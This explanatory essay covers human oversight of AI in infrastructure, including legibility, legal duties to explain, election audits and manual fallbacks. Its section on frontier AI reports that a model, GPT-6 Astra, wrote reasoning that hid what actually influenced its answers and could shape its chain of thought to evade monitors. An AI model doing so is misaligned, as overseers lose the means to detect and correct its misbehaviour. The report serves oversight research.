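These experiments tested AI systems that are now several years old. So did most of the 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined in the broadest review. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. They did better than people without an AI, but often added nothing to what the AI could do by itself. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

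The pattern seems to persist with newer language models, which give fluent explanations that anybody can read. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

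### When checking costs less than redoing the task

The sources in that experiment let people check an answer without working it out from scratch. This may explain why some explanations help and many don't. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit, and tested this in five studies with 731 people.

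In one study, participants had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Solving a large maze takes a lot of effort, but if the AI highlights its route, anyone can quickly see whether the route runs through a wall. In hard mazes, these explanations reduced over-reliance, though the benefit shrank when they were harder to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that people had been able to check the AI's answers but hadn't found it worth their time.

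An explanation helps when using it to check the AI's answer takes less effort than redoing the task. Fok and Weld (2024) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice.

Some arithmetic makes the condition more exact. Let *p* be the chance that a timetable is bad, *L* the loss if the operator accepts a bad one, and *d* the share of bad timetables that a check catches. A check that costs *c* is worthwhile when

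*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one timetable in 50 is bad and each bad one takes 1,000 minutes of staff time to put right. Accepting a timetable unseen then loses 20 minutes on average, while redoing it by hand takes 60, so the operator would rather accept it. A chart of predicted tank levels is worth reading because it takes 3 minutes and catches 90 percent of bad timetables, which saves 18 minutes on average. A list of the model's 40 most important inputs takes 25 minutes to work through. That is much faster than redoing the timetable, but longer than the 20 minutes she would save on average even if the list caught every bad timetable, so she will glance at it and approve.

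The condition is therefore necessary but not always sufficient. A reliable check that is quicker than redoing the task saves time for someone who would otherwise have redone it. But someone who would otherwise have accepted the answer will check it only if the loss she expects to avoid outweighs the effort, and she has even less reason to check if that loss would fall mainly on residents of another district.

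The condition fits the other experiments fairly well. Seeing that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom makes it easy to check the model's addition but no easier to judge what the apartment is worth. Highlighted words in a law-school question don't show that the answer follows. But researchers proposed the condition after many of these results were known. A maze is also unusual because anyone can see at once whether a route works, while there may be no quick way to check whether a timetable will cope with next week's heat.

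People can also misjudge how long a check takes. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in recordings of sleeping patients, with help from either an AI that explained its choices or one that didn't. All of them said the explanations helped them check the AI, and one praised how much faster the work went. But on average, the phases with explanations took about twice as long. The extra time may have been useful, since some participants said the explanations made them look again and question their own decisions. Still, a utility that relies on operators' impressions of a display to staff its night shift could schedule too few operators.

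Whether an explanation has to be faithful also depends on what the person is checking. A chart of tank levels helps the operator check the timetable even if the AI used a completely different method to produce it. An auditor who wants to know whether the AI lowered one district's pressure to save money needs its real reason, so an explanation that merely sounds plausible could do more harm than none. Rudin's objection therefore matters much more to the auditor than to the operator.

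### What is known about professional operators

Much less evidence comes from working control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in the control rooms of electricity transmission companies as "still in its infancy". One of the first such tools in use is GridOptions, at the transmission operator TenneT (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*). Operators choose among several plans it offers for relieving an overloaded part of the grid. This keeps people involved, but the choice doesn't help if all the plans rely on the same mistaken forecast.

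*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* found that in a simulated industrial control room, an AI that recommended actions during plant disturbances could improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. But as operators came to depend on the recommendations, their situation awareness (their understanding of what was happening in the plant) could fall. Such operators may handle a disturbance well with the AI's help but be less able to take over if it stops.

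Telling operators where an AI is weak seems more promising than explaining every output. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which teaching some participants about a specific weakness of the AI supporting them improved performance. This takes little effort. For example, an operator who learns once that a scheduler underestimates demand on public holidays then knows which timetables to check. However, it works only for weaknesses that are already known.

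Professionals can also use explanations to find weaknesses in a system. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers commented aloud as they watched two AI agents manage simulated traffic. The display showed which other aircraft an agent had treated as relevant to each decision. The controllers noticed that one agent was treating a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, although the closing speed was only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". They could easily diagnose this excessive caution because they already knew how to judge closing speeds. Someone who had never controlled traffic would have learned little from the same display. A system can therefore become less legible as experienced staff leave.

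This was a design exercise that collected controllers' opinions, so it doesn't show how many serious errors they would catch at the end of a long shift. It also tested whether people could understand an agent's decisions and didn't examine whether they could replace the agent. None of the experiments on over-reliance asked engineers to rebuild a system from its explanations, which is the task that matters most for lock-in.

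CISA and its partners advise operators to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but they call it "an open question" whether these techniques would be adequate for operational technology. That description is fair, because little research has involved professionals running real plants.

### Reading the reasoning of frontier AI

Language models seem to offer an easier kind of legibility because many of them write out their reasoning in words, step by step, before they answer. Developers use a second AI, called a monitor, to check this reasoning, known as the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. A supervisor with no training in machine learning could in principle read it too. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

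On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor was less able to work out what the model did from the record it left.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra did a task and a monitor then answered a question about it, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw the chain of thought, the actions, or the full record. A monitor scores higher by catching real cases and avoiding false alarms.

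Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor at most reasoning lengths, and monitors with the full record generally did worse too. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. Longer chains of thought removed most of the difference, but not all of it. In some health questions, the patient's stated opinion changed Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion. Rudin warned about unfaithful explanations, and in this case the model itself wrote them.

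Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. The testers told models to solve problems while following an instruction about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. A model that can do this can produce reasoning that gives a reader no information about how it reached its answer.

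OpenAI gives several reasons not to overstate the problem. Its most worrying results mostly come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra followed safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. The company found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Monitors given only the model's actions did better with Astra than before, although in one test this was because Astra hid a violation more clumsily. But OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that its present systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is studying alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words.

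Some of the outside concern was about Astra's design, which Fortune (2026) reports uses "looped Transformers". These pass information repeatedly through the same parts of the network, so the model can do more work before writing anything down. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but is still investigating what did.

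Astra's results don't apply to most pump schedulers, which are not language models, but they would matter to a utility that put a language-model agent in charge and relied on staff or another AI to read its reasoning. The vendor could replace the agent with a version that writes better timetables but gives shorter reasons, and staff might not notice what information was missing. The utility could guard against this by repeating the planted-fault test for every new version and keeping the old one until operators pass the test with the new one.

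The utility could also monitor what the agent does and ignore what it writes. Limits in the pump controllers work this way and would stop an agent from draining a tank whatever its reasons. But OpenAI notes that actions alone often don't show whether a failure was deliberate or an honest mistake. If pressure in the high district drops every evening, an auditor can't tell from the tank levels alone whether the agent has misjudged demand or has found that it can save electricity by underserving those residents.

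## Whether legal requirements to be understandable have protected people

The residents of the high district may not have to rely on the utility's goodwill to learn why their water pressure drops. Lawmakers and courts already require some organisations to make automated systems understandable. Their requirements are of three kinds:

- A duty to disclose obliges an organisation to tell people that it uses an automated system, or to publish facts about it. The water utility might have to announce that an AI writes its pump timetables.
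- A duty to explain obliges it to give reasons to the person a decision affects. A resident could ask why her pressure was low last Tuesday.
- A duty to be checkable obliges it to keep evidence with which outsiders can test a result without trusting the system that produced it. Residents could compare the utility's pressure figures with a gauge that the vendor doesn't control.

Any of these duties can fail because organisations ignore it, because nobody uses the information it produces, or because people use the information and suffer the same harm anyway.

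### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, imposes disclosure duties on employers that use software to score or rank people for jobs and promotions. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

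The auditor compares how often the tool selects different groups. If it passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look further. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had published both.

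The figures don't show that some 95 percent of the employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such software, might have posted the report on a page they missed, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things, so two firms with identical software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

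Job seekers got little from the law. The students usually couldn't find the documents, and none of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The researchers knew of no complaints to the city.

The researchers also couldn't tell whether discrimination had fallen. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but the published ratios are probably better than the typical ones. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The law did affect at least one firm, which told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

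Later evidence suggests that the city missed many breaches. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. When the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

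Defenders of disclosure can fairly reply that New York's law was weak. A public register of audits, and inspectors with the power to ask employers what software they use, would remove much of the uncertainty. The state's recent order requiring utilities to report on their AI is better in one respect, because the regulator already knows which companies are utilities. But each utility may still have to judge what counts as AI, and the reports don't help residents who never hear of them.

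### The right to an explanation

A duty to explain should be more useful to an individual, since it concerns her own case. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, includes such a duty. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Where the law allows such a decision, she can usually ask for a human to review it and can contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

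The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found the credit-rating firm had broken the law by failing to give her meaningful information. She then had to go to another court to enforce that finding, and in 2022 that court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her.

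On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough.

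A firm cannot refuse to explain a decision merely because its method is a trade secret. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the firm can keep its algorithm from the customer, but a court or data protection authority may see the disputed information and must weigh the customer's interests against the firm's.

This duty is much more precise than New York's, but enforcing it took a determined person years of litigation over a cheap phone contract, and most people would have given up. In April 2023 drivers supported by a union used the same rights to persuade an Amsterdam appeal court to order Uber to explain how software had contributed to their dismissals. Uber did not fully comply, and a court later ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Both cases suggest that companies resist the duty and that courts will enforce it. Nobody appears to have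 measured whether wrongful refusals or dismissals have become rarer. One can't assume that they have, given the laboratory finding that explanations often make people agree with an AI.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and known risks. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in them.

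There is no evidence yet on whether either works. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before then.

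These laws would probably do little for the residents of the high district. The Act lists AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so the utility might get proper instructions from its vendor, although a scheduler that mainly saves electricity may not count as a safety component. But the right to an explanation in Article 86 expressly excludes systems listed under infrastructure. The GDPR is unlikely to give residents that right either, because a timetable that lowers the pressure of a whole district doesn't use any one resident's personal data to make a decision about her.

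### Can a duty of oversight make a bad system look safe?

Some critics think such requirements can do harm. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms, a duty similar to the one Article 14 of the AI Act later imposed for high-risk systems. Green argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies ask of them, because they often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look safe. An agency can buy a doubtful algorithm, assign an official to oversee it and answer every criticism by pointing to the official. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that built it.

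Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that bad oversight doesn't prove that all oversight is useless. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an overseer can be effective if she has the power to affect the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over her own conduct and the right intentions. Legislators could write these conditions into law. The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or biased, and proposes institutional safeguards that don't depend on trusting them, such as requiring them to justify their decisions, rotating them and having several people decide together.

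Green's remedy has the weakness he warns about. A public review can become a formality, and an employer in New York can cite its bias audit as a safeguard just as an agency can cite its official. Still, he seems right about any law that treats a person's presence as protection without testing what that person can do. Testing the water utility's night operator with planted faults would provide roughly the kind of evidence he asks for. If she misses most of the faults, the utility should not tell the public that she is supervising the AI.

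### Checking an election without trusting the machine

The third duty is most developed in elections. In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory. A voter saw a message that her vote had been registered, but neither she nor the polling staff could tell whether the machine had stored what she chose. An official institute had tested a sample machine, but the interior ministry refused to publish the reports because they contained company secrets.

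After two voters complained, the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) found the use of the voting machines unconstitutional. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and "without special expert knowledge". The court considered that publishing the test reports, or even the software's source code, would contribute little, because only specialists could evaluate them and their checks would cover a stage long before the vote. It also worried that one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas forging many paper ballots takes a lot of work and carries a high risk of discovery.

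The court said that voting computers could satisfy the constitution if they also printed each vote on paper for the voter to check and officials to keep. It let the 2005 result stand because there was no sign that any machine had gone wrong, but its ruling removed a system that could have hidden errors. German federal elections have since relied on paper ballots. The change was easy compared with replacing other infrastructure, because most of the country had never stopped counting by hand, and the court noted that preliminary results were usually ready within hours even without the machines.

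American computer scientists had reached a similar principle three years earlier. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed fault or change in its software can't produce a wrong result without leaving a sign that people could find. Rivest (2008) proposes a test in a later paper with the same title. If an enemy who secretly replaced all the software could change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software.

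A scanner that reads paper ballots passes this test because people can count the same ballots by hand, while a touchscreen that stores votes only in its own memory fails. Rivest calls a system that passes strongly software-independent if officials can also correct an error they detect without holding the election again, as they can when the paper ballots have been kept.

Rivest advises, "Verify the election results, not the voting system". This avoids having to explain complicated software, because people can find a scanner's mistake without understanding what caused it. He rejects testing some machines during an election as a substitute, partly because malicious software might detect the test and work correctly until it ended.

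### How a risk-limiting audit works

Recounting every ballot is expensive, so several US states use risk-limiting audits. Officials choose a risk limit, which is the highest chance they will accept that the audit misses a wrong winner. They then compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine result until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and *Auditing Elections* explains that the hand count replaces the reported result.

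One simple method, published by Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates in 2012, works like a bet. Suppose the machine count shows Ann beating Bob by 60 percent to 40. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on Ann each time officials draw a ballot. A ballot for Ann multiplies his money by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and one for Bob multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The audit stops once he has at least $20.

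If the election was really a tie, the two kinds of ballot are equally likely and the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, so the bet is fair. If Bob really won, the bet is worse than fair. A gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most one chance in 20 of ever turning $1 into $20, which gives a risk limit of 5 percent. For a limit of 1 percent, the audit would continue until he had $100.

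If Ann really did win by 60 to 40, the gambler's money tends to grow. When 90 of the first 150 ballots are for Ann, he has

1.2<sup>90</sup> × 0.8<sup>60</sup> ≈ 20.5,

and the audit is over. In general, if the margin is *m* (0.2 in this example) and the risk limit is *α*, officials should expect to draw about 2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*² ballots. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the work, while the total number of voters hardly matters.

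| Reported result, two candidates | Margin | Ballots expected at a 5 percent risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0.20 | about 150 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.10 | about 600 |
| 51 to 49 | 0.02 | about 15,000 |
| 50.15 to 49.85 | 0.003 | about 670,000 |

The last row is roughly what Georgia faced in the November 2020 presidential election, when the machine count showed Joe Biden 0.3 percent ahead of Donald Trump. Workers would have had to find each of those ballots separately among the boxes of 159 counties. The state counted every ballot instead because, according to the Carter Center's *Georgia 2024 General Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025), that was less work.

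Staff sorted and counted just over five million ballots by hand in nine days. The *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) by VotingWorks, the non-profit that assisted the state, gives Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857. The statewide total differed from the machine count by about 0.1 percent, and the winner was the same. The hand count also revealed more than 5,000 votes that four counties had mistakenly left out, in one case because nobody had uploaded a memory card.

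The machine count in Georgia had the right winner, so the hand count showed that counting by hand at that scale is practical, but not that it can overturn a wrong result. In a smaller election, a 2006 primary in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, a hand count of the paper ballots did reverse the outcome. Officials had programmed the scanners with the wrong order of candidates, so the scanners credited votes to the wrong people.

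Checkable results don't always persuade people. In January 2021, Trump was still pressing Georgia's secretary of state to "find" enough votes to change the result, but the secretary could refuse by citing a count that didn't depend on the disputed machines.

The method also relies on voters to check their ballots. Most Georgia voters use a touchscreen that prints a ballot with a code for the scanner and text for the voter. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the state's 2024 audit counted the text. If the touchscreen printed the wrong name, a recount would repeat the error unless the voter had noticed it. University of Michigan researchers ran a mock election with machines that altered every ballot, and only 6.6 percent of participants who received no special prompting told a poll worker that something was wrong. That rate could still expose widespread tampering if officials took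 the complaints seriously.

Officials must also be able to show where the ballots have been. The Carter Center found the 2024 audit credible overall, but observers in Fulton County could not follow the ballots after staff divided very large batches into new piles. In a disputed election, that kind of gap could make a recount hard to trust.

### The Post Office computer that courts presumed reliable

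Britain's Post Office scandal shows how much harm people can suffer when they cannot check a computer's results. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who managed these branches were mostly self-employed and had to cover any shortfall. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. A subpostmaster could count the cash in her till, but she had no independent record to check Horizon's figure against.

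Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, saw a £2,000 shortfall double as she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting because she had signed accounts that she knew didn't balance. Her case fits Green's warning about blame well, since she had to answer in court for the computer's figures after signing them off.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

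English law made these cases very hard to defend. Until 2000, prosecutors using computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless there was evidence that it had not. That presumption might be reasonable if defendants could get such evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and the log of known errors. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon records and did not get much of what they wanted. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

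The position changed when 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together and obtained the error log. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including those of Hamilton and Misra, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and that about 10,000 were eligible for redress. The government has paid more than £1 billion in redress.

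The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025 but had not replaced it by the end of that year. The main argument for keeping some presumption is that the old rule was a nuisance in simple cases. If prosecutors had to prove that every breath-testing device was sound, drink-driving trials could turn into disputes about software. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a compromise that would make anyone relying on a complicated system disclose its known faults and security failures at the start. This would be a small burden where the system is sound, and it would have helped Misra a great deal.

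The inability to check Horizon's figures was not the only cause. The Post Office also hid evidence and prosecuted people long after it had reason to doubt the system. But it could do so for fifteen years partly because nobody outside the Post Office and Fujitsu could show that the figures were false. Horizon was ordinary software whose code Fujitsu's engineers could read, but this did not protect the people in the branches.

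### An independent gauge for the high district

Of the three duties, the duty to make results checkable has the best evidence that it protects people. Paper records have confirmed a disputed result in Georgia and reversed a false one in Iowa, and Horizon suggests that people can be harmed when such records are missing. Researchers could not tell whether the one disclosure law examined here had helped anyone. People have won some court cases using the right to an explanation, but its effect on harm is unknown. None of this evidence concerns pumps, breakers or valves, so applying it to physical infrastructure is a matter of judgement.

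The principle carries over easily to low water pressure, at least. A regulator could send an inspector to the high district with a portable gauge on randomly chosen evenings. If pressure falls below the legal minimum on one evening in ten, 30 visits have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such evening (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). The inspector wouldn't need to understand the AI, and the vendor couldn't arrange good pressure only for the inspections because it couldn't predict them.

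The gauge works because the inspector can compare its reading with a legal minimum, as an election official can compare a count with marked ballots. The inspector has no such standard for judging whether tonight's timetable was the best one, or whether the AI has treated two districts fairly when both are above the minimum. A gauge reading can also come too late to help a dialysis patient. A year of bad readings would give the board a good reason to replace the scheduler, but the board would still need another way to run the pumps.

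## How a human-operable fallback is designed

Suppose a year of bad gauge readings persuades the water utility's board to switch off its AI scheduler. The board can do this only if enough water keeps flowing afterwards, and a human-operable fallback is meant to ensure that it does. People often mistake simpler mechanisms for such a fallback.

### Four mechanisms that people confuse

| Mechanism | What it does | At the water utility | What it leaves undone |
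|---|---|---|---|
| Stop control | Halts the AI's actions | A switch in the control room cuts the scheduler off from the stations | Nobody is planning the pumping |
| Override | Replaces one decision with a person's | An operator keeps the pump at station 12 running because a main has burst nearby | The AI still plans the other 59 stations |
| Automatic safe state | Puts equipment into a condition that avoids damage, without waiting for a person | A controller that loses contact with the scheduler turns its pump off, so the pump can't run dry or overfill the tank | Nothing refills the tank |
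| Human-operable fallback | Delivers a stated minimum service without the AI for a stated time | Crews run the hospital districts' pumps by hand from a printed timetable | Other districts lose pressure and the crews get tired |

A system in a safe state may still be running. *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems* (Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues) suggests two safe states for AI-controlled oil and gas drilling: keeping the current settings or running a pre-programmed shutdown. Keeping the current settings would work badly at the water utility, because pumps left running would eventually overfill their tanks, and tanks whose pumps were off would empty.

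### Why a lift can stop and a ventilator can't

Stopping is safe when the system then stays in a harmless state. In a typical lift, springs press the brakes shut and electricity holds them open, so the lift stays where it is when the power fails. The passengers may be trapped for an unpleasant hour, but they are usually safe.

If a ventilator stops, a patient who can't breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes, so hospitals keep a self-inflating bag by the bed. A nurse can attach it in seconds and squeeze it by hand to push air into the patient's lungs, without electricity or software. But each bag occupies one person for as long as the patient needs it, so a ward with 20 ventilated patients would need 20 people if all the ventilators stopped at once.

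Each power station can have a safe state, but the grid as a whole has none in which it still supplies electricity, because generation has to match consumption from second to second. Automatic controls at the power stations correct small imbalances, so the grid can run for a while without new instructions. If an imbalance grows too large, protective equipment disconnects power stations and customers to prevent damage, which can unbalance the grid further. After a complete blackout, operators have to rebuild the grid from the few power stations that can start without outside electricity, and this can take a day or more.

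The water utility is in an easier position than the grid or the ventilator ward because its tanks hold about twelve hours of water when full.

### Six tests of a fallback

| Test | Question | How the water utility could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Does the fallback still work after the AI and everything the AI relies on have failed? | The hand controls require a login through the vendor's cloud |
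| Physical access | Can staff reach it in the conditions they are likely to face? | A flood has closed the road to the station |
| Authority | May the person on shift use it without waiting for permission? | The night operator needs approval from a director who is asleep |
| Capacity | Can it deliver the stated service for the stated time? | Crews can reach only a third of the stations |
| Trained people | Can the people on this shift operate it? | The only people who know how have retired |
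| Time | Can they do all this before serious harm occurs? | The tanks were already low |

A fallback has to pass all six. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each, it would have only a 53 percent chance of passing them all (0.9<sup>6</sup>).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, uses most of these tests. Under its guide for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), manual action counts as a backup only if operators can take it in time and can reach the equipment under the conditions of the emergency. The equipment must be of adequate quality and unlikely to share the main system's fault, and a study of how people perform the task must show that the action is feasible and reliable. Operators also need working instruments. Without a level gauge, for example, a pump crew with a hand switch would have to guess when to use it.

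The authority to switch off an AI system depends partly on the contract. CISA and its partners advise operators to specify when they can disable AI features and to keep that control themselves. Authority also depends on the organisation, since staff may hesitate to switch off a system in which their managers have invested money and prestige. Experiments are needed to find out whether people keep the skills to take over.

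### How many people does it take?

Suppose the utility has lost both the AI and its remote connection to the stations. Each of the 60 stations needs a visit every 8 hours, and each visit takes 1.5 hours, including travel. In a 12-hour shift:

- 60 stations × 12/8 visits = 90 visits.
- Each crew can make 12/1.5 = 8 visits.
- 90/8 = 11.25, so the utility needs 12 crews.

Running twelve two-person crews on each of two shifts takes 48 people a day. Their schedule leaves about 45 minutes per shift for breaks. If the fallback has to last fourteen days and people work every other day, the utility needs 96 people.

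A utility with 14 field staff can form 7 crews and make 56 visits a day. At three visits per station, that covers about 18 stations if the utility can spread its crews evenly over the day. With four crews by day and three by night, the night shift could cover only 16 stations.

A plan to "keep the water running by hand" therefore has to state which service it preserves, such as working pressure in the 18 districts that contain the hospitals and the dialysis clinic. If all districts are the same size, those 18 have only 30 percent of the homes. The earlier target of four in five homes would require 48 stations and 36 people a day. The board should decide in advance who will go without water, because otherwise a night operator may have to decide.

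Time can be a tighter limit than staff. Even with 12 crews on duty, each has five stations to visit, so the first round takes 7.5 hours. If the tanks are full, this leaves 4.5 hours to notice the failure, decide what to do and send the crews out. But the AI lets tanks run down when electricity is expensive, and the station controllers allow them to fall to a quarter full, about three hours of water. Starting from that level, 12 crews that set off immediately could reach only 24 stations in time. The utility could keep every tank at least three-quarters full, which would leave 1.5 hours to spare, but it would have to pump more water when electricity is expensive.

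If only the AI has failed, a team of about four could plan the pumping for all 60 stations from the control room, as four schedulers did before the utility bought the AI. This requires that the remote controls still work and that people can use them without the AI vendor. A utility that mainly fears lock-in can therefore protect itself much more cheaply than one that also fears losing its whole control network. It loses this advantage if the AI vendor owns the radio links, because leaving the vendor would then mean losing remote control too.

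### When one fault disables the backup too

Engineers often protect a service by installing a spare, but a spare that runs the same software can fail from the same bug. Suppose a controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If two controllers fail independently, the chance that both fail that day is 1 in a million. If they share software with a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of hitting a bug that stops it, both fail together about once in 10,000 days, roughly a hundred times as often, and adding a third copy wouldn't reduce that risk.

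The NRC guide lists three things that make duplicated digital systems vulnerable to common-cause failure: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies or interactions. When this happens, the systems may fail to act when they should, or they may act when they shouldn't, for instance by opening a valve unnecessarily.

The shared part can be easy to miss. The guide mentions power supplies, communications and even maintenance tools. At the water utility, a technician might use one infected laptop to set up both the main controller and its spare. The printed timetable could also repeat the AI's mistakes if staff copied it from the AI's past timetables.

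Separate utilities can share a weakness too. PJ Media's *The FBI’s Water Warning Raises a Hard Question for Every Mayor* (2026) quotes an FBI notice about hackers who had been attacking internet-connected water controllers since 27 July. The FBI warned that outside firms had set up some of the victims' networks in similar ways, which might let the attackers use the same method on more than one utility. A town that plans to borrow crews from its neighbour should check whether the same attack could affect both.

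### Independent manual controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have worried about common-cause failure since the 1960s. The concern grew as plants replaced analogue equipment with digital systems, and in 1993 the NRC adopted a policy on it. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, set out the NRC staff's proposal to revise that policy. The Commission approved the proposal with changes in May 2023, and Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, issued the result to staff. Anyone who proposes a digital control system for a reactor must now:

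1. Assess whether the plant has enough different layers of protection against a common-cause failure, in proportion to the risk.
2. Analyse each such failure using realistic calculations, methods based on risk, or both.
3. Show that other measures can prevent or limit the failure, or that it adds little risk. Otherwise the plant must have a different means of doing the job, automatic or manual.
4. Provide displays and manual controls in the main control room that are unlikely to fail with the digital system.

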